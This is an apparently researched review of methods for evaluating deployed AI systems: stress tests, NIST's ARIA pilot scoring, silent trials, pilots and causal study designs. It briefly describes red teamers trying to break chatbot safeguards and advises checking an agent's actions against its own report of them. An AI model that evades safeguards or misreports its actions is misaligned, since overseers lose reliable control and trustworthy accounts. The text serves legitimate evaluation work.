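One example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee mentions in passing that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the material as a mental health crisis. That classification triggers a crisis plan, a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match, and the remark is handled as a high-priority case with a formal report.

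Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault, because the model responded sensibly to the crisis plan it received. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not its source. Neumann and Singh argue that evaluators also need to follow data from one component to the next. This is difficult because each company usually sees only the parts it runs, and an open model helps little if the software around it is closed. AI agents make it even harder because they can choose tools as they go, creating a different chain for each task.

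Evaluators should therefore include measures at the hand-offs. The employer could count how many messages the outside service flags, how many flags become reports, and how many of those reports a clinician would consider justified. It could also run the service with and without the retrieved messages to test whether the false alarm came from an interaction between components or from one classifier alone.

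The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often cascades cause harm or how much harm evaluating them would prevent. Its claim that unintended failures become "inevitable" when no single actor can observe the interactions is therefore stronger than its evidence.

### Do these methods lead to better decisions?

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothetical case cannot replace observation, and they call for trials in real deployments. *CIRCLE* reports no trial either. In March 2026, the programme meant to put it into practice was still developing its test environment and its hub for publishing indicators, according to *Real-World AI Evaluation*. Other frameworks are at a similar stage. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents a method for auditing AI projects that claim to serve the public interest, but leaves applying it to 15 projects for later. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI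 Systems* (2026) examined its framework's effectiveness by asking participants how much potential they saw in it.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reviewed 37 publications on 27 tools for finding and reducing ethical problems in AI. Most evaluations assessed whether people could use the tool, and few assessed whether it changed what they built. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found that most of the 161 studies of practitioners they reviewed relied on interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

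*Farsight* (2024) comes closer to a real test. It compares an existing guide with Farsight, a tool that helps developers imagine possible harms while they build a prototype. People using Farsight listed about four more harms than people using the guide, with no significant difference in how likely or severe the harms were. The extra harms are useful if the original list was too short, but the result does not show that anyone made a better product or turned down a bad one.

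The case for context specification therefore rests mainly on logic. An organisation that never asks about rejected applicants is unlikely to measure what happens to them. But asking takes time and money, and a trial could test whether the benefits justify the time and money spent. For example, it could randomly assign some purchasing teams to write a context brief and compare how often each group later has to withdraw a system.

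### Who gets asked, and what it costs

Companies mostly consult the people who might buy or use their products. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on.

| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
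| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58 percent had involved typical users. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Consultation tended to come late, when practitioners tested prototypes, and none of the ten practitioners interviewed had set a system's objectives with users or other affected people. The sample was not representative, since most participants came from an online recruitment platform. The survey also covered development, not the deployments that *CIRCLE* is meant for. Still, Deng and colleagues, in a much larger review, also found that companies involve users late and often indirectly.

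Schwartz and colleagues write that their process needs varied expertise and large groups of participants, which many teams may not be able to manage alone, but they give no figures. Practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review said attempts to bring in outside experts had failed because the budget was too small or the timelines did not match. Some feared that a lack of resources would make the exercise a formality.

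One of the few concrete figures comes from outside AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this estimate was made in hindsight. The pilot was a small effort for a company of Google's size, but five months is a long time for a school choosing a chatbot.

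### Keeping the list finite

Almost any effect leads to another, so evaluators need a rule for where to stop. A workable rule is to include an effect only if they can explain how the system could credibly cause it and if some plausible finding about it would change the decision. The railway operator would include effects on rejected applicants, because evidence that the ranking overlooks good controllers could stop the purchase. It could leave out effects on regional wages, which one employer's hiring tool is unlikely to change.

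Evaluators can then rank what remains. With STPA, they can start with the most serious losses and stop when time runs out. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how closely they match a product's technical features, operation and users, which gives a team a short list to start from. But past incidents are a poor guide to new kinds of harm, and a ranking depends on whose losses count as serious.

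Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The disclosures covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Companies write these filings for investors, and the law does not require them to account fully for harm to others. An organisation that ranks effects only by what they might cost it could similarly overlook harms to society. It would help to give affected outsiders a say in the ranking and to record in writing each effect left out and the reason. The organisation can then check this record against complaints and incidents once the system is in use.

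## How can a system be tested with people before anyone relies on it?

Evaluators can test a system in stages that bring it closer to real use. They can run scripted tests, ask people to attack the system, watch ordinary users try it on low-stakes tasks, run it on live cases without using its output, and finally let a few staff use it. Each stage can expose problems that the others miss. A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined the first three, and its overall scores depended heavily on the rule for combining the results.

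### Five kinds of test

| Test | Source of the inputs | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | A fixed list of prompts | Whether basic functions and safeguards work | What people will ask, or do with the answers |
| Red teaming | People trying to cause failures | Ways in which safeguards can fail | How often ordinary users will meet those failures |
| Field test | People doing realistic tasks | How users phrase requests and judge the answers | Rare failures, and consequences in users' own lives |
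| Silent trial | Live cases in the intended setting | Accuracy and number of alerts on current local cases | How staff respond to the outputs |
| Limited pilot | Real users and real cases, on a small scale | Effects on decisions and workload | Small effects on outcomes, and effects of wide adoption |

These tests are ordered only roughly by realism. A silent trial uses real cases but has no users, and a field test has real users doing low-stakes tasks, so a hospital that has done one may still need the other.

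Whichever test they choose, evaluators need to set up the system as people will use it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends accessing the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. Evaluators must also isolate the test environment from live services. An agent that handles refunds, for example, could work with a copy of the payment tool that sends realistic replies but moves no money. Evaluators can also make the copy return nonsense or stop working to see what the agent does.

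According to the guidance, fixed scoring rules suit objective checks, such as whether an email contains a personal address. Human judges are the most reliable but cannot score everything. A language model can score far more, but its scores may vary between runs and it may share the biases of the system it is judging. Evaluators should also compare an agent's actions with its own report of them.

### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users in the ARIA pilot

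The pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme included seven applications from five organisations and used three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode. In Meal Planner, it had to fit recipes to a person's diet and allergies. In Pathfinder, it had to plan a trip using accurate information.

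The scripted tests were short, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. In one script, the user asks for the plot of *Friends* up to an episode near the end of the fourth season, then asks about two characters' love interests. Such a test can confirm that a safeguard works on a direct question, but it gives little evidence of how the safeguard works in a long conversation.

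Red teamers then tried to break the safeguards. In Pathfinder, they might try to get a chatbot to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Withholding permitted information also counted as a failure, so an application could not pass by refusing to answer. The number of successful attacks depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so it is not an estimate of risk in ordinary use.

Red teaming can be done by a small group. According to NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), five of the research organisation's staff stress-tested an assistant for people who care for older adults before study participants used it. A group like that can find obvious faults cheaply, but colleagues may share assumptions that caregivers do not.

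ARIA's field testers chose a series, meal or trip and chatted with the system until they felt they had the information they needed. They then rated the answers and said how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing these ratings with the judgements of trained annotators who read the conversations. It calls the difference the exposure-perception gap. For instance, a traveller given an invented opening time may still rate the answer as accurate.

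The questionnaire captures more than a benchmark does, but it records what people intended to do, not what they later did. The published scores also have no control group like the one in the medical-advice experiment, so they cannot show whether the applications helped anyone.

### How the index turns ratings into a score

NIST converted the annotators' and testers' answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and combined them in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Higher numbers mean greater risk, despite the index's name. The pilot version covers only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application does what its intended use requires and does so consistently.

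The index is a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and one overall score at the top. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, give the rule for moving up it:

1. Average the answers to each question across conversations.
2. Average the questions, separately for annotators and testers. For field testers' own ratings, use the median in this step and the previous one.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' scores within each kind of test.
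4. Take the largest of the three test scores as the overall score.

For the Pathfinder application, the annotators' score for red teaming was 3.52 and the red teamers' own score was 2.24. In the field test, the annotators' score was 3.06 and the testers' was 1.67. The scripted test has only an annotators' score, because no human tester took part in the conversation.

red teaming = (3.52 + 2.24) ÷ 2 = 2.88

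field test = (3.06 + 1.67) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.36

scripted test = 0.72

overall score = largest of 2.88, 2.36 and 0.72 = 2.88

The published scores for the other two examples follow the same rule. The last row of the table below shows a simple average of the three tests, which is not part of the index.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
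| Red teaming | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |
| Overall score (largest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

### Why the rule matters

A different test determines the overall score in each column. Meal Planner's 6.30 comes from the scripted test and would be the same even if every red teamer and field tester had found no flaws in the application. Averaging its test scores would give 4.16 instead.

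*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the largest score, as an example, to prevent strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another. An application that pleases ordinary users but fails against any attacker should not look safe. However, the smallest or oddest test can then decide the result.

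That may have happened here. Greenberg and colleagues note that Meal Planner's high scores came from small samples. All eight scripted prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for a vegetarian version and one for food that was "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the scripted test and the field testers' ratings. Users may have missed problems that annotators saw, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real meal planning.

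The first explanation cannot account for most of the gap, because annotators judged the field conversations too. On the five questions they answered for both tests, their scores average 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field test, so the conversations themselves evidently differed. A developer would want to read the scripted answers and run more prompts before deciding whether the application or the script was at fault.

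The choice between a median and a mean can matter just as much. In field testing, TV Spoilers scored 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. Preventing spoilers was the safeguard's main purpose, but the good result there doesn't affect the median, which is 5.00. Using the mean of the five scores, 3.33, would lower the field score to 3.46. Red teaming would then determine the overall score, which would fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

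NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The pilot scores also come without any measure of uncertainty. They therefore don't establish that Pathfinder is safer than Meal Planner. The tree is more useful for finding out why a single application scored badly, because a developer can trace a high number down to the question that produced it.

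### Disagreement among annotators

In the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. The main question was whether a safeguard had failed. Before calibration, in which annotators discuss hard cases, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times, or in 15 percent of the decisions they attempted. They did not attempt a decision in another 223 cases because of their answer to an earlier question.

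The report also lists 267 calibrated decisions, of which 49 (18 percent) were yes, compared with 29 percent of the uncalibrated yes-or-no answers. A reported failure rate can therefore depend on which labels evaluators count. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the drop does not show how far discussion changed people's minds.

Annotators can disagree about facts, such as whether a plot detail comes before or after the cut-off, or about judgement, such as whether a recipe meets a vague preference. The design document calls for them to settle differences by consensus and, where they cannot, to record each view separately without taking a majority vote. Separate records preserve information that an average loses, because a middling average could mean either that half the conversations contained a clear failure or that the annotators split over every one.

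A few of the questions may not distinguish between applications. In the field tests, annotators scored the three applications 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for low-value information, although the applications did quite different jobs. The pilot had two annotators and 65 annotations in that category, so it is hard to tell whether the applications shared a fault or the question measured something about the annotators or the scale.

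NIST also decided after the testing which questions would count towards the index. This carries the same risk as *CIRCLE*'s late choice of metrics. The report suggests choosing the questions when future evaluations are designed.

### What a television spoiler can stand in for

NIST deliberately chose low-stakes scenarios because it could not let volunteers search for, say, instructions for a biological weapon. In the pilot plan, TV Spoilers, where volunteers search for plot twists, stands in for easier access to dangerous information. Meal Planner stands in for worse performance for some groups of people, and Pathfinder for confident false statements. Proxy scenarios like these are safe and repeatable, and they let evaluators test different systems on the same task.

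It is uncertain whether the results carry over to real risks. Someone determined to cause harm may spend weeks on an attack that a volunteer would abandon in minutes. Developers may also protect dangerous information with safeguards quite unlike a rule about spoilers. Meal Planner is closer to a real hazard, since a recipe containing nuts can hurt someone with an allergy, but a tester who won't eat the meal has less reason to check it. The design document leaves evaluators to establish in each round how well the scenarios represent the risks.

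The pilot was also small. Greenberg and colleagues report ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, while the plan was to have several thousand field testers in later rounds. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. The pilot is best read as a trial of the method. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

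### FRAME and the variety of users

Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who worked on ARIA's design, have since proposed a larger scheme. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to have thousands of people use commercial AI systems in a shared "testing sandbox". Their white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should study the differences between users instead of averaging them out.

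Waters uses the term "user entropy" for these differences in how people express what they need, interpret and adapt the output, and fit the system into their own goals. Two dispatchers might ask the same chatbot about the same delayed train. One pastes in the full timetable and checks the reply against it, while the other types a single line and forwards the answer to passengers. The chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt, which adds further variation.

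In information theory, entropy is a number that is zero if everyone does the same thing, and two bits if people divide equally between using an answer, editing it, ignoring it and giving up. The white paper gives no such formula for user entropy, so for now it is something to observe rather than calculate. The information theory formula would not be enough by itself, because it treats a helpful difference between users the same as a harmful one.

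The sandbox would run each scenario with panel members and again in scripted chatbot sessions without people. Panel members would work as they normally would, while logs recorded whether they used the output, overrode it or went back to their old method. Human evaluators and a language model would then score both sets of records with the same guide. Differences between the panel and scripted records would suggest what the script misses about users, and differences between the human and model scores would suggest what automated scoring misses.

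A transport company could use FRAME's trials to find out which steps in rerouting and notifying passengers still need a dispatcher. FRAME would recreate the company's workflow to avoid exposing the company's private data. It could also recruit specialists, as it proposes to do with nurses and civil servants. Sponsors would pay for the trials but, according to the white paper, would have no control over methods or publication.

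The March 2026 paper on FRAME gives a detailed design but no results, and it leaves the exact formulas for the indicators to later work. It is too early to say whether a shared panel would predict what happens in a particular company better than a small test with that company's own staff.

### Running a system silently

A silent trial uses live cases instead of invented tasks. Tikhomirov, Semmler, Prizant and colleagues (2026) define it in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* as testing a model's performance on new cases as they arrive in the intended clinical setting, without affecting patient care or the institution's operations. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model this way.

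On the two surgical wards, the software would score each patient as readings came in and store its alerts without sending them to nurses' phones. Evaluators would later check which patients had deteriorated. They would find the 49 false alerts per 1,000 patients before any nurse had spent time on them, and could change the alert threshold.

A test on old records might miss some problems. In a finished record, a blood pressure reading that a nurse entered late may look as though it was available all along, but the live system has to work without it. A silent trial also makes outcomes easier to interpret, because nurses don't see the alerts. Once nurses act on alerts, a correct warning may prevent the deterioration it predicted and so look like a false one.

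Silent trials are useful mainly because they provide local evidence. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a major gap in evidence about how medical AI performs where it is used, including whether it is safe and fair there. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance on silent trials, told mivision that she would like them to become mandatory for hospitals adopting AI.

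A silent trial, even a mandatory one, doesn't test how nurses respond to alerts, because staff don't see them. It could show that an alert came an hour before a patient deteriorated, but not whether anyone would have gone to the bedside. It can also create an ethical problem if a researcher sees an alert that staff do not. Evaluators can agree beforehand when to tell staff about an alert, or review the alerts only after the patients have gone home.

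The method suits alerts and risk scores better than chatbots. Evaluators can record what a chatbot would have replied to a patient's first message, but the patient's second message would depend on that reply. Agents pose a similar problem because each action changes the conditions for the next one.

### Letting a few people use it

In a limited pilot, staff see the outputs and can act on them. The hospital might turn on the alerts in one ward for two months while keeping its existing early warning score as a safeguard. Evaluators could time how long nurses take to reach the bedside, ask why they ignored particular alerts, and check whether they neglect other patients. Some people rely on the system during the pilot, so the hospital needs a named person who can switch it off and a rule for when to do so.

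A pilot can give an organization reason to abandon a system, as when Amsterdam dropped a model for screening welfare applications. But pilots can also make a system look better than it would in ordinary use. Managers may choose an enthusiastic hospital ward, the supplier may fix problems unusually quickly, and staff may take more care because they know someone is watching.

Most pilots are also far too small to measure rare outcomes. If the alert reduced deaths from 17 to 16 per 1,000 patients, even an ideal randomised comparison would need about 250,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A pilot on one ward can show that nurses respond sooner, but if it found no change in deaths, that would be very weak evidence that the alert has no effect on them.

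### Deciding when to go further

Singapore AISI suggests two kinds of threshold for judging whether a system is ready for the next stage. The first covers failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, which developers must fix and then test again. The second covers all other failures, for which evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, people doing the same job, or similar systems.

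The first kind of threshold becomes stricter as the number of testers grows. If none of 19 field testers encounters a dangerous answer, the true rate among users could still be as high as 15 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 testers with no failures, and they would have to resemble the people who will use the system.

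## How can one tell what the system itself caused?

Evaluators can tell what a system caused by comparing people who had it with similar people who did not. The surest way to make the two groups similar is to assign the system at random. Other designs can work when randomisation is impossible, but each depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check about what would have happened without the system.

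### Why users alone cannot show the effect

Suppose a chain of clinics offers its clinicians an AI assistant that reads their notes during a consultation and points out possible mistakes. The chain wants fewer treatment failures, meaning patients who are still ill two weeks later or need emergency care. For each patient, Y(1) is the outcome if the clinician has the assistant and Y(0) is the outcome if not, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average effect is:

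E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

E stands for the average over all patients, so a value of −0.005 means five fewer failures per 1,000. Each patient reveals only one of the two outcomes. It is tempting to compare clinicians who chose to use the assistant with those who did not, but that comparison mixes two things:

difference between users and non-users = effect on users + difference that would have existed anyway

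Comparing clinicians who use the assistant with those who don't can overstate its effect, because the clinicians who signed up may be more careful. Suppose 1.2 percent of treatments fail among users and 2.0 percent among non-users, a difference of eight failures per 1,000. If the users' rate would have been 1.5 percent without the assistant, it prevented only three per 1,000.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. It covers 2,906 hospital admissions that triggered an AI alert. The "AI-guided" group consisted of the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and the rest counted as usual care. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the AI-guided group (1.06 against 2.07 percent). But every patient had an alert, so the study compares responding to alerts with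 not responding. Staff may have had good reasons for leaving some patients alone, and a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little chance of being counted in the AI-guided group. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences between the groups.

### Randomising patients or clinicians

On average, randomisation removes the second term in the equation, because careful clinicians and sicker patients are equally likely to be in either group. Evaluators still have to choose what to randomise. If the clinic chain randomised patients, each clinician would have the assistant for some consultations and not for others. This design needs the fewest patients, but it assumes that using the assistant with one patient does not change how the clinician treats the next.

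That assumption often fails, because people learn from a system, tire of it or come to depend on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They distinguish four effects, which the clinic chain could measure after six months:

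| Clinician's experience of the assistant | Failures per 1,000 patients (invented) |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 20 |
| Has it today for the first time | 15 |
| Has had it for six months | 17 |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 22 |

The immediate effect is 15 − 20 = −5. The habituation effect is 17 − 15 = +2, perhaps because clinicians have started to ignore the warnings. The global effect is the sum of the two, 17 − 20 = −3, and the chain needs to know it before giving the assistant to everyone. The skilling effect is 22 − 20 = +2, which suggests that clinicians have become worse at working alone. In a trial that randomised patients, clinicians who had already lost some skill would see the control patients, so the assistant would look better than it is.

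Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning patients in groups, such as everyone a clinician sees. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, in which some clinicians always have the system, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This design can separate all four effects, but a simple split between clinicians can estimate the global effect with fewer participants.

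### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 2.0 percent of treatments fail now, and the chain wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If patients were independent of one another, each arm of the trial would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The first two numbers come from the significance level and the 80 percent chance. The second bracket measures how much outcomes vary between patients, and the last is the difference to be detected.

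Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With m patients per clinician, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 91 patients and a correlation of 0.01, that is:

1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9

10,800 × 1.9 ≈ 20,500 patients per arm

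The chain therefore needs about 225 clinicians in each arm. Adding patients per clinician is a poor substitute for adding clinicians. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 clinicians provide less information than 10,000 independent patients, however many patients they treat, so a trial with 100 clinicians per arm could not reach the required 10,800.

The size of the expected effect matters even more.

| Failure rate with the assistant | Patients per arm, if independent | Patients per arm, with clustering |
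|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 1.7% | 31,700 | 60,200 |

Researchers can be tempted to plan for a large effect, which takes fewer patients to detect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Kenya, was planned around a halving of failures from 2 to 1 percent, with a target of 9,000 patients. A trial of that size can rule out a large benefit but may easily miss a modest one.

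### Uneven uptake and spillover

Some clinicians in the assistant's arm will switch it off, but evaluators should still count their patients in that arm. This is called analysis by assigned group, or intention to treat. Excluding these clinicians would bring back selection bias, since they may differ from those who keep using the assistant.

This makes the measured effect smaller. If the assistant cuts failures by 0.5 points for clinicians who use it, but only 60 percent do, the arm as a whole improves by 0.3 points (the last row of the table), and the trial needs almost three times as many patients. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 recovers the 0.5 points, provided that being assigned the assistant makes no difference to clinicians who never use it. A manager deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the 0.3, and a designer deciding whether to make it easier to use needs the 0.5.

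Participants in the control arm can also blur the comparison by using AI on their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this unsanctioned use among the threats specific to these trials. If clinicians without the assistant consult a chatbot on their phones, the trial no longer compares AI with no AI. It may still be the right comparison for the clinic chain, because staff would keep consulting chatbots if the chain didn't buy the assistant.

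Spillover means that one person's access to a system affects someone else's outcome. If clinicians pass on what they learn to colleagues in the control arm, the two arms become more alike and the trial understates the benefit. Competition for staff makes the trial overstate it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital's plan to put patients with high risk scores on a watch list, where one physician assistant can monitor only a limited number per shift. Suppose a trial switched on alerts for a random half of the patients, and help reached that half ten minutes sooner but everyone else ten minutes later. The trial would show a 20-minute gain, although giving alerts to everyone might gain nothing. Randomising whole wards would fix this if each ward had its own staff.

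### Rolling out in steps

An organisation that has already decided to install a system everywhere can still randomise the order in which sites receive it. In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics switch from control to intervention one group at a time until all of them have the system. This design is easier for managers to accept because no clinic is left out.

The weakness of a stepped-wedge trial is that more clinics have the system late in the study than early on. If failures fall everywhere as the flu season ends, the analysis will attribute the drop to the system unless it separates the system's effect from changes over time, as *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) warns. Many analyses also assume that the effect is the same in the first month of use as in the sixth. If the effect changes the longer a clinic has the system,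 the single estimate becomes an average that may weight some months more than others, according to *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025). That average could hide the declining effect of an assistant whose warnings people gradually learn to ignore.

Without randomisation, evaluators can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the system. Deaths on the two surgical wards with the deterioration alert fell from 20 to 16 per 1,000. If deaths on similar wards without it fell from 22 to 19, the estimate is:

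(16 − 20) − (19 − 22) = −1 per 1,000

The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that the gap between them would have stayed the same without the alert. This assumption fails if, for example, the hospital chose the two wards because they had just had an unusually bad year, since they would probably have improved anyway.

Evaluators can check whether outcomes in the groups moved in parallel before adoption. But *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that when all adopters start at the same time, evaluators can't test the assumption that the groups would have stayed parallel without the system. If the gap between the groups was already changing, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) offers a way to project that change forward, but evaluators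 must then assume it would have continued.

Staggered adoption, in which users or projects start using a system at different times, can also bias estimates, because a standard analysis may use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. If the effect on early adopters is still growing, the analysis subtracts that growth from the estimated effect. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the AI coding tool Cursor in open-source projects, used a newer estimator designed to avoid this bias.

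### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many AI systems trigger an action when a score crosses a threshold. In a medical system, for example, patients just above the threshold get an alert and patients just below it do not, though the two groups are otherwise nearly the same. A jump in outcomes at the threshold is therefore evidence that the alert had an effect. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, also suits school warnings, such as Wisconsin's labels for pupils at risk of dropping out.

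The key assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain that this assumption may fail if staff can influence a score to get the treatment they prefer, or if another rule uses the same threshold. Evaluators can check for unusually many scores just to one side of the threshold, or for jumps there in age and other characteristics that the alert could not have changed. Finding neither does not prove that the assumption holds.

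*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the design at Stanford Hospital. Epic's deterioration model rescored patients every 15 minutes, and a score of 65 triggered an alert instructing the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations (emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. The estimated effect on deaths was a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6.

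The intervals are wide because only 963 of 9,938 patients scored within seven points of the threshold. These patients were also older, with a median age of 76 compared with 67 overall. The result applies to patients who scored near 65 and may not hold for someone who scores 90.

A subtler difficulty is that Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which an alert can itself affect by changing later scores. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows how this can distort the results. A patient who would have climbed to 80 without treatment might reach 65 and get an alert. If treatment works, 65 remains their highest score, and they land just above the threshold among patients who were never going to get much worse. The patients just above the threshold are then no longer comparable to those just below it. In one of Hait's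 invented examples, a true fall in risk of four percentage points appears as a rise of one point.

The usual check for a pile-up of scores can miss a difference in the kinds of patient on each side of the threshold. If treatment lowers some patients' later scores while closer monitoring raises others', the number of patients on each side can still balance. Using each patient's first score helps, as long as early and late alerts work equally well, but narrowing the window around the threshold does not.

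Gallo and colleagues recognised the risk, found no sign of a pile-up and expected any bias to make the alert look less effective than it was. Hait showed that the bias can go in either direction but did not reanalyse the Stanford data. The finding on escalations is still decent evidence, and better than most hospitals have for such alerts, but a single result with an interval that nearly reaches zero should not be treated as conclusive.

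### Following a trend

Without a threshold or a comparison group, evaluators may have only one series of measurements. They can then use an interrupted time series, in which they compare many measurements taken at regular intervals before and after the system arrives and look for a sudden shift or a change in slope. This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the system.

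A time series is a clear improvement on comparing two averages. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* describes a ward where self-harm had already been declining for two years before staff changed the environment. A before-and-after comparison could have credited the changes with that decline, but the time series showed no significant reduction due to them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* is a before-and-after study in which deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points once two emergency departments had an AI system, and that decline may also have begun before the system was introduced.

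A time series, like any before-and-after comparison, cannot separate the system's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. Adding a comparison hospital helps, because general improvements should appear there too. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* describes a patient-safety programme in which outside forces changed behaviour at both the participating and control sites.

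### Outcomes that nobody sees

In some settings, a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A judge who detains a defendant before trial will never find out whether that person would have missed a court date. A bank does not learn whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released (15 percent) miss court. If the judges had released everyone, between 105 and 405 defendants would have missed court, depending on how many of the other 300 did. That is a rate of 10.5 to 40.5 percent, and the records alone cannot narrow the range. They therefore cannot show whether a tool that recommends releasing some of those 300 works well or is dangerous.

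Judges respond to things they see in court that nobody writes down, so evaluators can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, without strong assumptions, evaluators can then calculate only a range. Even complete records might not be enough, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to learn from.

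Randomising which judges see the tool allows a fair comparison of outcomes for all their defendants, but the conclusion still depends on which outcome is measured. A tool that persuaded judges to detain more people would automatically reduce missed court dates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an alternative measure that also penalises each detention.

### When a better process is a poor guide to outcomes

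A surrogate outcome is a measure, often a process measure, that evaluators use to predict the outcome they care about. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, clinicians with the AI wrote better notes, but the difference in treatment failures was not statistically significant.

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still mislead. Suppose the clinic chain's old records show failures in 1.5 percent of cases with complete notes and 2.5 percent of cases with incomplete ones. The assistant raises the share of complete notes from 50 to 80 percent, so the predicted failure rate falls:

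before: 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 2.0%

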